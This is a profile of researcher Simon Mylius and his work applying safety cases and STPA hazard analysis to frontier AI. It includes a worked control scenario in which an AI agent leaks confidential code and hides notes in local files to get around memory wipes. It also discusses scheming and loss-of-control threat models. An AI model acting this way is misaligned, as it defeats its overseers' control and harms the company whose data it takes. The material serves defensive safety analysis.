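# Simon Mylius: from systems-safety engineering to frontier AI risk research

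## Career: from hydrogen and electric vehicles to AI safety

Simon Mylius is a chartered engineer who worked for 13 years on hydrogen and high-voltage vehicle systems and now researches the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before a product goes on the road, vehicle engineers look for hazards and argue that it is safe enough, and afterwards they study what went wrong. Mylius's published work on AI, which begins in February 2025, covers the same three tasks.

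Mylius's background in safety engineering is relevant to AI because AI developers now face the problem of showing, before release, that a complicated product will not hurt people. Makers of aircraft, trains and cars have faced this problem for decades, and Mylius thinks their methods can solve much of it for AI. Whether they can depends on how closely an AI model, together with the company and software around it, behaves like other engineered systems.

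Systems engineering is the discipline of designing and integrating many parts, including people, into a working whole. It is a separate job because a system can be dangerous even when every part meets its specification. A hydrogen bus, for example, has high-pressure gas tanks, a fuel cell that turns the gas into electricity, a high-voltage battery, software that opens and closes valves, a driver, and depot staff who refuel it. The bus could become dangerous if the software cut power to a ventilation fan to save the battery while hydrogen was leaking nearby. Engineers call such a system safety-critical because its failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage.

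Hazard analysis is the search for such dangers and their causes, ideally before anyone gets hurt. A hazard, in the sense Mylius uses, is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions, and a loss is an outcome that the people affected regard as unacceptable. Hydrogen collecting under the roof of the bus is a hazard, a spark is the worst-case condition, and the resulting fire is the loss. The findings are then used in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the bus, the main claim might be that it is safe enough to carry passengers on ordinary roads, supported by separate claims about leaks, crashes and electric shock, each based on tests or calculations.

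Chartered engineer is a British professional title that an engineering institution awards after other engineers have reviewed the candidate's training, experience and judgement. It is evidence of competence in engineering but does not cover AI research.

### Thirteen years in vehicles

Mylius reports spending 13 years integrating safety-critical systems in hydrogen and high-voltage automotive applications. They give this account on the Future of Life Institute's page *Simon Mylius*, part of the non-profit's listing of researchers who work on existential risk from AI. According to the profile *Simon Mylius* from MIT FutureTech, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology research group where Mylius now works, they led systems engineering teams for over a decade.

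Neither page names an employer, but it was probably Ballard Motive Solutions, a British hydrogen vehicle firm. The Org's *Simon Mylius*, an entry on a website that compiles company staff lists, places a person of that name there from 2010, first as engineering director and then as director of engineering, and dates their chartered status to October 2015. The firm was called Arcola Energy until the fuel-cell maker Ballard bought it in November 2021. Ballard's *Industry Perspectives* says the company made the purchase because the difficulty of powertrain integration was slowing the adoption of fuel cells in heavy vehicles. *Arcola Energy*, a profile in the trade magazine Energy, Oil & Gas, says the firm was formally founded in 2010.

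The director and the AI researcher are probably the same person. The name, profession and chartered status match, and 13 years from 2010 would end in 2023, a year or two before the first AI paper. This is an inference, because neither Mylius nor any of these organisations explicitly says so.

### The stated reason for the move

Mylius gives two reasons on the Future of Life Institute page. The first is that established safety-engineering methods are "mature and proven, yet largely absent from frontier AI development". Mylius names safety cases, incident investigation and STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a four-stage method for finding how a system's controls can fail to keep it safe). The second is that Mylius believes "the window for building robust governance infrastructure is closing".

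There is decent evidence for the first reason, at least as things stood in 2025. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) looked at the safety frameworks in which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI set out when a model needs extra protection. The companies mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting as ways of finding hazards, but none described a systematic method. They may do more in private than they publish. "Largely absent" also fits the developers better than the researchers around them. The Centre for the Governance of AI had already begun to explore safety cases for frontier AI with the UK's AI Security Institute in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024*.

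The word "proven" needs qualifying, because in the car industry these methods are backed by standards. ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, specifies how much safety work a given level of risk requires, and DO-178C does the same for aircraft software. Barrett, Fox and colleagues, including Mylius, point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) that frontier AI has no such standard, so each developer has to decide for itself when it has done enough. An engineer who moves from vehicles to AI can use the same methods, but without much of the support that made them effective. The record in older industries is also imperfect. Mylius cites the Nimrod Review, the 2009 inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft in Afghanistan, for its lessons about safety cases, including the advice to keep such analysis focused on action.

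The point about time is a judgement that Mylius does not argue for on the page. It helps explain why he moved quickly afterwards, with two papers and a conference talk in the first half of 2025.

### The taskforce and the fellowship

Mylius's first known step into AI safety was the AI Governance Taskforce, a research programme that Arcadia Impact runs for experienced professionals. For the summer 2026 round, Arcadia Impact (2026) invites senior or mid-career professionals who want to apply their expertise to the governance of frontier AI. Participants work remotely and unpaid in small multidisciplinary teams, for about eight hours a week over 12 weeks. A team leader runs each project and an outside expert guides it. Ulster University, which had a legal scholar in another round, says the programme aims to build participants' knowledge, skills and portfolio of work through policy research.

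Those are the 2026 terms, and Mylius's round may have differed. Its exact dates are unclear, but the team was still consulting sources on 7 December 2024 and its paper came out in February 2025, so the work probably ran through that autumn and winter. If the hours were similar, each member had just under 100 hours for a paper of more than 40 pages.

That paper, by Barrett and colleagues, is about how much confidence a safety case deserves. Mylius drafted the parts on handling doubts about the argument and on choosing which doubts to investigate first. According to the acknowledgements, Marie Buhl helped to scope the project and Benjamin Hilton gave feedback on its direction. Both had already co-written work on safety cases for frontier AI. Hilton supervised Mylius's next project, and Buhl reviewed it.

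Mylius next joined the Winter Fellowship 2025 at the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, a research organisation that advises governments and companies on AI and trains people to work on it. Unlike the taskforce, the fellowship is full-time. It lasts three months and is for people who intend to work in AI governance. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its director Ben Garfinkel writes that the training programmes exist because the institutions that have to make decisions about AI, above all governments, lack expertise. A record 74 people went through the fellowship in 2025, counting all cohorts, and GovAI hosted groups in both London and Washington for the first time. That year, former participants in its programmes went on to organisations including Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the AI Security Institute.

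Mylius used the three months to apply STPA to frontier AI, and the resulting paper appeared in June 2025. Its worked example was a safety case that other researchers had sketched for an AI agent doing research inside an AI company. Hilton, who supervised Mylius, had co-written the sketch. His knowledge of it must have helped with the details, but his involvement also means that the exercise was not an independent audit.

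### A talk to the AI control researchers

In *STPA & AI Control*, a short talk from the same months, Mylius (2025) presents the method to people who have never used it. The AI safety organisation FAR.AI dates the recording to 27 March 2025. Mylius starts by asking how someone who builds a safety case can be confident that it covers everything important. The audience's subject was AI control, the practice of putting safeguards around a model so that it cannot do harm even if it tries to. Mylius warns early on that "control" has a second meaning in STPA, where it covers any command that one part of a system gives to another.

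The example is an AI agent that might send a company's confidential code to outsiders. Mylius names the loss (the company's intellectual property) and the hazard (the agent transmits sensitive data), maps who gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back, and then asks how each command could become unsafe. In the selected case, the agent hides notes in local files to keep the information after the system wipes its memory. The causes Mylius lists are weak monitoring, missing limits on what the agent may do, and a mistaken picture of how it would behave.

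Mylius says that STPA covers organisational and human factors that other kinds of hazard analysis leave out, that its fixed steps make it easier to hand parts of the work to AI, and that its diagrams help explain risks to people who know little about AI. Mylius also cites a pilot at Google as evidence that the method needs little staff time. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and found problems that, in their view, could have been corrected early enough to prevent four serious incidents. The pilot is encouraging about the time required, but it concerned the reliability of Google's services and the engineers were judging with hindsight, so it is weak evidence about what STPA would catch in a frontier AI system.

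### MIT, the OECD and Arcola AI

After the fellowship, Mylius worked less on foreseeing failures and more on recording them. According to the OECD's profile *Simon Mylius*, they went on to lead the AI Incident Tracker at MIT, a tool that classifies reported AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm or acted against its user's intent. They also lead the AI Governance Mapping project, which sorts governance documents by the risks they address. MIT FutureTech runs it with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). This work in part continues their earlier work, since Mylius counts incident investigation among the proven methods that AI lacks.

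The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists Mylius under academia as a member of its Expert Group on AI Incidents. Mylius was also technical lead of the Loss of Control Observatory for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The project, which has funding from the AI Security Institute, monitors public sources for early signs of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. On the Future of Life Institute page, Mylius describes this role in the past tense and the MIT work in the present, so the role had probably ended by then.

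None of these roles has a public start date, and the job titles differ between sources. The pages titled *Simon Mylius* on the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, and Manifund, a charitable funding platform, give two more versions.

| Profile | Role at MIT | Role at Arcola AI |
|---|---|---|
| MIT FutureTech | Researcher, AI Incident Pipeline Manager | none given |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Incident Tracking and Governance Mapping Lead | none given |
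| OECD | Affiliate Researcher | none given |
| Future of Life Institute | leads the AI Incident Tracker | "founded" |
| Manifund | Senior Researcher, AI Risk Initiative | co-founder |

Some of these may describe the same job, with one title for the formal status and another for the daily work. Some of the other differences probably arise because the descriptions are out of date. Both MIT biographies call the 2025 fellowship recent, which suggests that they date from that year and have not been updated. The best guide to the present is the Manifund profile as of September 2026, which lists Mylius as co-founder of Arcola AI and a senior researcher at MIT FutureTech's AI Risk Initiative, in charge of the incident tracker and the governance mapping. The profile does not establish when Mylius took up any of those positions.

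"Co-founder" is also the safer word for Mylius's role at Arcola AI, because one of several founders can truthfully write "I founded", but a sole founder is unlikely to claim to be a co-founder. These profiles don't give the company's founding date or name any other founders. Mylius describes a platform that gathers data on AI incidents from many sources in real time to detect new kinds of harm before they escalate.

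## Safety cases: which doubts to investigate first

A developer that writes a safety case for an AI model will probably have a long list of doubts about it and limited time to investigate them. Mylius's main contribution to the February 2025 paper on safety cases is a method for choosing the order in which to investigate them. Mylius wrote the paper with Steve Barrett, Philip Fox, Joshua Krook, Tuneer Mondal and Alejandro Tlaie as part of the Arcadia taskforce. According to the paper's contribution statement, Mylius drafted sections 5.2 and 8, on handling and ranking doubts, and contributed to the conclusions. Mondal drafted the section on calculating confidence, which Mylius's method uses.

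### From one large claim to many small ones

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as starting from the assumption that the system is unsafe, so that the developer has to argue otherwise. The taskforce team took its example from a 2024 template by Arthur Goemans and colleagues for arguing that a model cannot cause serious harm through cyberattacks. The top claim is that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. The two supporting claims are that the model would not give attackers extra help with conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the second claim relies on noticing such attacks quickly and switching the model off.

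Barrett and colleagues expanded this part of the template. In their version, the developer claims that it can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support this: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within the next five, and the model goes offline within one more.

Each of these rests on evidence, such as a successful test of the shutdown procedure, and on a side-claim about why the evidence is good enough, for instance that the test resembled a real emergency. Another side-claim is that the three steps follow each other without delay. If there were delays between them, the total could exceed seven days even if every step met its deadline.

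### One open doubt is enough

The team assessed this argument with Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) write in *Assurance 2.0* that ordinary safety cases had worked well for traditional systems but poorly for new ones, such as autonomous systems driven by machine learning. Under their method, a developer first makes the positive case, then searches for defeaters (specific doubts that, if upheld, undermine a claim), and finally decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable.

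The seven-day claim has two defeaters in the team's example. D1 is that attackers have used new techniques for many weeks before anyone noticed, which casts doubt on the one-day detection claim. D2 is that managers under pressure to keep the system online may ignore the shutdown procedure, even if it worked well in a test.

According to Mylius's section 5.2, the detection claim counts as unsupported until someone investigates D1, and so does every claim above it, including the top claim about cyber risk. If the investigation is inconclusive, these claims stay unsupported. If the investigators uphold the doubt, the developer has to change the system or the argument. The detection claim becomes false if D1 was an exact defeater, which states the direct opposite of the claim, and stays unsupported if D1 was only exploratory.

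This is a strict rule, but it stops a lot of good evidence in one place from hiding a gap in another. It is harder to apply to the doubts that a developer wants to accept. Assurance 2.0 requires a risk assessment for each of them. If the doubt is about detecting unknown attacks, the assessors would have to estimate the harm from attacks they cannot describe. Barrett and colleagues expect the same problem with other harms from frontier AI. They suggest putting more weight on resilience but don't develop the idea.

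### How confidence shrinks

Even when the logic is sound, an executive will want to know how likely the argument is to be right. Bloomfield and Rushby's method gives each component a probability and carries the results upwards. The team chose these values purely for illustration:

| Claim | Confidence from evidence | Confidence in side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 |
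| Updated safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Model offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| No delay between steps | none | 0.8 |

If the seven components are independent and all of them must hold, confidence in the seven-day claim is the product of the seven numbers, about 0.17. A more cautious method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from one. Here the result is negative, and the team rounds it up to zero.

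The team then worked backwards from a target of 95% overall confidence. If confidence p is the same in each of the seven components, then p^7 = 0.95 and p is about 99.3%. The cautious method gives almost the same answer. A full safety case would be much larger than this fragment, and by the same arithmetic one with 50 components would need about 99.9% confidence in each. That figure seems hard to justify for a judgement like whether executives would switch off a profitable product.

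The independence assumption is doubtful, because the same staff and budget may serve monitoring, updating and shutdown. Barrett and colleagues say that both methods rely on this assumption, but the cautious method does not. If the seven doubts add up to 5%, the chance that at least one component fails cannot be more than 5%, however the failures are related. Correlation therefore cannot raise the confidence required in each component above 99.3%, but it could lower it to 95% if all seven components always held or failed together.

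A different structure might help more. Suppose a developer has two arguments for the same claim, either of which would be enough, and 90% confidence in each. If the arguments are independent, confidence in the claim is 99%, but if both depend on the same test, the second adds little. Barrett and colleagues suggest exploring such structures and methods that represent dependence, such as Bayesian networks. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) has since presented a method that treats sub-claims differently according to how independent and diverse they are.

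For now, the numbers are more useful for comparing arguments than for deciding whether a system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) already held this view in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, and the team came to agree. Practitioners seem even more sceptical. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

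### Mylius's ranking procedure

Ranking doubts only requires comparing them, so it is a reasonable use for these numbers. The developer has to settle every doubt, but the order affects how much work that takes and how soon the developer finds a fatal problem. If the model is already in use, finding the problem sooner also leaves less time for harm.

Mylius puts defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument first, such as a flaw in a reasoning step. Next come those that would force the largest redesign of the system or the argument if upheld, because a redesign can make earlier investigations worthless. The team then gives each remaining defeater a score and starts with the highest:

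$$\text{score} = \frac{w_P \times \text{probability} + w_I \times \text{impact}}{w_E \times \text{effort}}$$

Probability is the estimated chance that investigators will uphold the defeater. Impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if they refuted it, and effort is the team's estimate of the work involved. All three run from 0 to 1, and the team sets the weights in advance.

In the worked example, neither D1 nor D2 affects a reasoning step or requires a much larger redesign than the other, so the score determines which to investigate first. All the inputs are hypothetical, and the weights are 1.

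| | D1: attacks go unnoticed | D2: managers ignore the shutdown procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability sustained | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Impact if refuted | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score | (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38 | (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85 |

D1 comes first. Its impact figure comes from the calculation above: refuting it would raise confidence in the detection evidence from 0.6 to 0.85, and in the seven-day claim from 0.17 to 0.25. (The impacts are slightly too high because the team rounded before subtracting. The exact values are about 0.07 and 0.02, which leaves the order unchanged.)

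A real team would need a way to estimate the probabilities. Tlaie's section of the paper describes a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each playing an expert and revising its estimate after seeing the others' answers. The panel's estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of the template's eight original defeaters, and 19% for the eighth, which is about models that scheme. The estimates varied little over ten runs, but that shows only that the panel is consistent. The researchers tested its accuracy on 100 general forecasting questions, which is weak evidence of how well it estimates doubts in a safety case. Because seven of the estimates are so close together, the order of investigation would depend mostly on the safety team's guesses about effort.

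### Does the formula work?

With equal weights, probability affects the scores much more than impact does. Barrett and colleagues point this out and recommend testing how the order changes with different weights. In the example, leaving out impact gives scores of 1.25 and 0.81, and D1 still ranks first. The imbalance would probably be worse in a full safety case, where overall confidence is lower and refuting any single doubt changes it less.

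This may matter less than it seems. Without impact, the score is probability divided by effort. Ranking doubts by that score minimizes the expected work of finding one fatal doubt, provided the doubts are independent and the team stops when it finds one. Starting with D1 takes 0.6 units of effort, plus 0.8 for D2 in the 25% of cases where D1 turns out to be unfounded, for an average of 0.8. Starting with D2 takes 1.01 on average.

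The scoring formula has two further problems that Barrett and colleagues do not discuss. First, the effort weight does not affect the ranking, because it multiplies the denominator of every score. Doubling it halves them all. Yet the paper suggests that a team with few resources may want to give effort more weight. Raising effort to a power would achieve this, because the penalty would then grow faster for the most laborious investigations.

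The second problem is that the formula adds together two outcomes that cannot both happen. A team gains the impact only if it refutes the defeater, but the score rises with the chance that the defeater is sustained. If that chance is 90%, the team has only a 10% chance of gaining the impact, yet the formula counts the impact in full. Multiplying impact by the chance of refutation would fix this. D1 would then score 1.28 and D2 would score 0.83, which leaves their order the same, but the order might change in a case with larger impacts.

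Mylius's own caveat, that the procedure assumes defeaters are independent, is probably more serious than either of these. Mylius expects that defeaters in frontier AI will often be linked. One test might settle two doubts at once, or a redesign that answers D1 might make D2 irrelevant. Some doubts may make sense only as a group. Mylius proposes trying other techniques on an example with linked defeaters. The only demonstration so far uses two doubts and invented inputs, so it cannot show how much time a real safety team would save.

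### Safety cases at AI companies

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects more broadly to safety cases for frontier AI, including the template the team used. It argues that these cases come too late, justifying the release of a finished model on the grounds that tests found nothing wrong. In aerospace, the case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. Barrett and colleagues would partly agree, since they say the safety case and the system should develop together. Mylius's second step also works best early, while a large redesign is still affordable.

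Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks. OpenAI has introduced them too, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), with a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, call full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledge how hard it is to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Bu Shuqing (2026) reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that under these guidelines a different team member looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a "dissent report", to which the training team has to respond. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the company also search for defeaters, because a developer's own staff may be biased towards finding its system safe.

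## STPA: finding hazards in the whole system around a model

A safety team has to identify doubts before it can rank them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (June 2025), which Mylius wrote alone during the GovAI fellowship, is about how to identify them. Mylius recommends that AI developers try a systematic method for identifying hazards, and tests one candidate, STPA, on the case of an AI agent working inside an AI company.

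### Do AI developers have a systematic method?

In mid-2025 Mylius found no systematic method in the safety frameworks of four leading developers. He concluded that without one, a developer cannot be highly confident that its safety case covers every significant risk.

The paper's premise is weaker now. Three months after it came out, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that its assessments include "systematic risk identification", though that phrase could cover anything from a method like STPA to a well-run workshop. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on risk-management standards, including ISO 42001. OpenAI went further in its September 2026 guidelines and wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

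Outside reviewers have still found large gaps. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), notes that international standards emphasise systematic processes for identifying risks, while company frameworks often do not even define risk explicitly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 10% for identifying unknown risks. The developer mentioned expert staff who probe its models for dangerous abilities, but did not commit to looking for new kinds of risk. A company-by-company table from the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists some developers as having no public safety framework.

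In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found that many frameworks concentrate on what a model can do or tends to do, and pay less systematic attention to how a company deploys it. They class this as a failure to apply what people already agree on, so more research alone would not fix it. As far as public documents show, Mylius's premise is therefore probably still right about the system around the model, which is the part STPA covers.

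### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed the theory behind STPA in the early 2000s. Leveson and John Thomas, also of MIT, wrote the 2018 handbook that Mylius follows. Engineers use STPA in the aviation, rail, defence and car industries.

Many older methods start from the parts of a system. In failure mode and effects analysis, for example, engineers work out how each component could fail and what would happen next. Fault tree analysis instead works backward from an accident to the failures that could have caused it. Both suit machines that become dangerous when something breaks.

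Some accidents happen when nothing has broken. Thomas gives an example in *A new approach to software safety using STPA* (2017). The software on an Airbus A320 stopped the pilots from using reverse thrust in the air. It registered a landing only when the weight on the landing gear and the speed of the wheels met certain conditions, and in one unusual landing they did not meet them at touchdown. The pilots could not override the software, reverse thrust came on nine seconds late, and the plane ran off the runway and caught fire. The software had done what its designers specified, so a search for faulty components would have missed the problem.

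STPA treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about its state. To do this well, the controller needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the process and a reasonably accurate picture of it. If any of these is inadequate, the controller can give a dangerous command without malfunctioning.

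Google's reliability engineers describe such a case in a December 2024 article for USENIX, an association for computing professionals. One of Google's tools reduces the computing quota of any service that regularly uses less than its share. In 2021 the tool received figures for a critical service that were far too low, and it calculated a lower quota from them. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that staff could stop a mistaken cut, but nobody received a warning that one was pending. The cut went ahead and caused a major outage. In the engineers' experience, people often understand the feedback in a system less well than the commands.

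### The four stages, applied to a shutdown order

Mylius's example is an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company and has access to confidential code. The first stage of the analysis lists six losses to the company and 18 hazards. The analysis then concentrates on the pair from Mylius's talk, in which the loss is stolen intellectual property and the hazard is an agent that sends sensitive data outside the company. The list leaves out losses to anyone else, although Mylius says a full analysis might include harm to national security.

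In the second stage, Mylius maps the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. The map has 14 elements, including the agent, the programs that monitor it, a human auditor and the team that maintains the safeguards. One of the commands is that team's order to shut the deployment down.

**Stage three: unsafe control actions.** An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard because someone gives it, withholds it, mistimes it or applies it for the wrong duration. The analyst checks every command on the map for all four possibilities. For the shutdown order, Mylius gives these examples:

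| How the order could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The team does not give it | Data is leaving the company and the deployment keeps running |
| The team gives it when it should not | The team shuts the deployment down although no data has left |
| The timing is wrong | The team delays the shutdown after an attempt to send data out |
| The duration is wrong | The deployment stays down long after the team has investigated and fixed the problem |

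A needless or overlong shutdown wastes research time, which is also on Mylius's list of losses, though no code is lost. It might make managers more reluctant to approve the next one.

In the Google engineers' version of STPA, a command has the wrong duration if it ends too soon or lasts too long. Mylius's example covers only a command that lasts too long. Ending too soon matters more for stolen code, because a team that restarted the agent before finding the cause would put the code at risk again. An analyst using STPA is prompted to consider duration but still has to come up with the right example.

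**Stage four: loss scenarios.** A loss scenario is an account of the causes that could produce an unsafe control action or a hazard. Mylius develops one for the delayed shutdown. The team detects an attempt to send data out, but waits because the company wants to finish a high-priority research task. Mylius identifies four causes:

- The company's goal of fast research conflicts with its security procedures.
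- The team wrongly believes that it can finish the task safely by watching the agent more closely.
- Security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown when research leaders resist.
- The people who decide underestimate the damage from a leak compared with the cost of a delay.

The code gets out, and staff learn that business priorities can override the shutdown procedure. The next step is to turn the causes into safety requirements. An obvious requirement here would be that security staff can stop the deployment without the research leaders' consent. Testing whether the shutdown mechanism works would not have revealed that need.

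The paper's three other scenarios deal with technical and human weaknesses in the safeguards.

### How strong is the evidence?

The shutdown scenario is plausible, and it breaks a vague worry about commercial pressure into causes a company could address. It is weaker evidence for Mylius's larger suggestion that STPA can find causes unstructured methods may miss, because the taskforce team had already raised nearly the same concern in February 2025, noting that managers under pressure might ignore a shutdown procedure. Mylius was on that team, so he knew of the concern before the STPA paper came out.

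The test was also easy. Mylius compared the results with a published sketch of a safety case that he acknowledges was never meant to be exhaustive, so almost any careful second look would have found something to add. One person did the analysis, on a published scenario rather than a live system. Nobody analysed the same scenario with another method, so there is no way to tell how much of the result came from STPA and how much from a good engineer spending three months on the problem. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might lead to similar results.

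The demonstration covers only a small part of a full analysis. The commands in Mylius's examples are numbered as high as 24, and asking four questions about each of 24 commands would make 96 questions. Mylius followed four unsafe control actions through to a loss scenario. These are enough to explain the method, but they give little idea of how long a full analysis would take or how many of its findings would be important.

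### From scenarios to a safety case

Mylius also proposes a way to turn the results into the claims of a safety case. Each level of the analysis becomes a level of the argument. For the shutdown example, the chain of claims might run as follows:

1. The agent is safe to deploy inside the company.
2. The deployment will not lead to stolen intellectual property.
3. The agent will not send sensitive data outside the company.
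4. The shutdown order, together with other controls, prevents this.
5. The team will not delay the order.
6. Commercial pressure will not cause a delay, because security staff have the authority to insist.

The last claim needs evidence, such as a written policy and records of drills in which security staff used their authority. A real case would have many branches at each level, one for each loss, hazard, command and scenario.

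The main advantage is traceability. If the company reorganises its security team, it can find and revise the claims that depend on the team's authority. It can do the same when an incident report contradicts one of the assumptions.

This structure does not solve the problem of confidence and may make it more obvious, because a full STPA would add many more claims that all have to be true. At every level, the argument also has to claim that the list of losses, hazards or scenarios is complete. STPA makes completeness easier to check but cannot prove it.

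### The proposed pilot

Mylius recommends that developers state in their safety frameworks which method of hazard analysis they use. He suggests that developers without a structured method try STPA on a small scale, with one or two people analyzing a single threat model. He thinks someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks. The analysts would interview the people who know the system, build the control structure, and list the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. They would then compare their list with the risks the company had already identified. The company would track the cost and judge the benefit by the number of new scenarios and the severity of the losses they could lead to.

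This would fill the most serious gap in the evidence, because the analysts would be working on a real system with help from its developers. But a fresh analysis by almost any method would probably find something that the first one missed, so new scenarios alone would not show that STPA was better. A fairer test would give a second pair of analysts the same number of hours and a different method, then have people judge both lists of findings without knowing which method produced each. That would roughly double the cost of a small pilot, which seems worth it before a company adopts STPA widely.

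### Objections and replies

Mylius answers five objections that a developer might raise.

| Objection | Mylius's reply |
|---|---|
| STPA involves too much process | Analysts can concentrate on the losses of most concern |
| It costs too much | The effort should match the possible harm, late fixes cost more, and companies can reuse much of the work |
| Companies lack the expertise | Staff can learn the method from courses, and companies can hire experts |
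| The results are subjective | Data on frontier AI risks are sparse, so expert judgement may be the best guide |
| Existing methods are enough | It is hard to check an unsystematic analysis for gaps or to update it |

The best evidence on how long STPA takes comes from Google, where the pilot that Mylius cites took two engineers five months of part-time work. According to the USENIX article, later analyses of some of Google's most complex systems took "engineer-weeks" each and found hundreds of scenarios. *STPA for program management* (2025) describes a smaller analysis, of a programme of training in generative AI, which took three people about 50 hours in total. These figures come from people who use and promote STPA, and they cover the analysis but not the repairs. Even so, a few weeks of an engineer's time is very little for a company that trains frontier models.

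The reply about expertise is less convincing. Holthaus writes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that learners need significant effort and then guidance from someone experienced. Google's instructors found that two days were too short to teach people to draw a useful control structure, which is only the second of the four stages. About half the people who registered for their three-day workshop on the whole method came, and most attendees did not go on to try STPA on their own systems. Mylius's estimate of a few weeks may be right for a safety engineer, but AI companies employ mostly software engineers and researchers.

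The complaint about process has some merit too. Analysts can set priorities at stage three, but only after building a detailed control structure. *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, an episode of Google's podcast The Prodcast, covers how to adapt pure STPA to make it more practical for commercial software. Holthaus says a typical control structure at Google has only 10 to 15 boxes, about the size of Mylius's.

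On subjectivity, Mylius reasonably argues that expert judgement may be better than invented probabilities. But two experts may not reach the same results. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) say that different analysts would plausibly produce different control structures and hazards from the same sources. They think no method can remove these judgements, and that the purpose of such methods is to let others inspect them. That is useful, but a company should not treat one analyst's list of hazards as complete.

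The strength of the last objection depends on which methods a company already uses. Mylius has a good case against relying on workshops alone, but his case is much weaker when a developer already uses another systematic method. Nobody has yet compared STPA with such a method on a frontier AI system.

### Later work on STPA and frontier AI

Researchers have taken up the idea quickly, although several of them know Mylius or each other. Steve Barrett, a co-author of the February 2025 paper, led a second Arcadia taskforce project, which consulted Mylius and produced Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues' *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). The paper gives analysts a set of prompts for finding ways that people could lose control of a system that contains AI. So far the prompts cover a simple arrangement of one controller and one process, but not groups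 of AI agents or systems that modify their own training. The team leaves open whether the approach would work for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a coding agent inside a generic AI company that they reconstructed from public documents. They added a loss that Mylius had not analysed, that of human control over the company's code and infrastructure. One of their unsafe control actions closely resembles Mylius's delayed shutdown, in which the oversight team orders the agent to stop only after it has produced harmful output. They attribute the delay to slow decision procedures and late warnings, whereas Mylius emphasised commercial pressure. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but it is not independent confirmation, because they had read Mylius's paper and thank him for comments on theirs.

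They also used a related method to look for gaps in what developers publish. The public documents name someone with the authority to expand a model's deployment but nobody with the authority to reduce it, and they do not specify who can pause or restrict a system. Such people may exist inside the companies, but an outsider would need to know who has this authority to check whether Mylius's scenario, in which security staff cannot insist on a shutdown, could happen at a given developer.

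Carlucci and colleagues found a limit of STPA when they used a third method to examine how safeguards could weaken while everyone does their job normally. Over several months, staff might grant more exceptions to the agent's restrictions, remove alarms that had never caught anything, and review more code in the same number of hours. Each change might be sensible, and no single command would be unsafe. The team recommends using the methods together, and says that only developers have the operational data to tell whether this drift is happening.

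Other researchers have applied STPA to much smaller systems. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) considers a calendar agent that moves a meeting to make room for a medical appointment and reveals the reason to coworkers. The researchers use STPA to derive a requirement that emails contain no private information without the user's permission, then turn it into a rule that software outside the agent can enforce. An automated search of a formal model of the agent found leaks only when the rules were absent. This is a stronger result than a list of scenarios, but the method works because the agent has one narrow task and three tools. The researchers say that general-purpose agents are difficult to secure this way.

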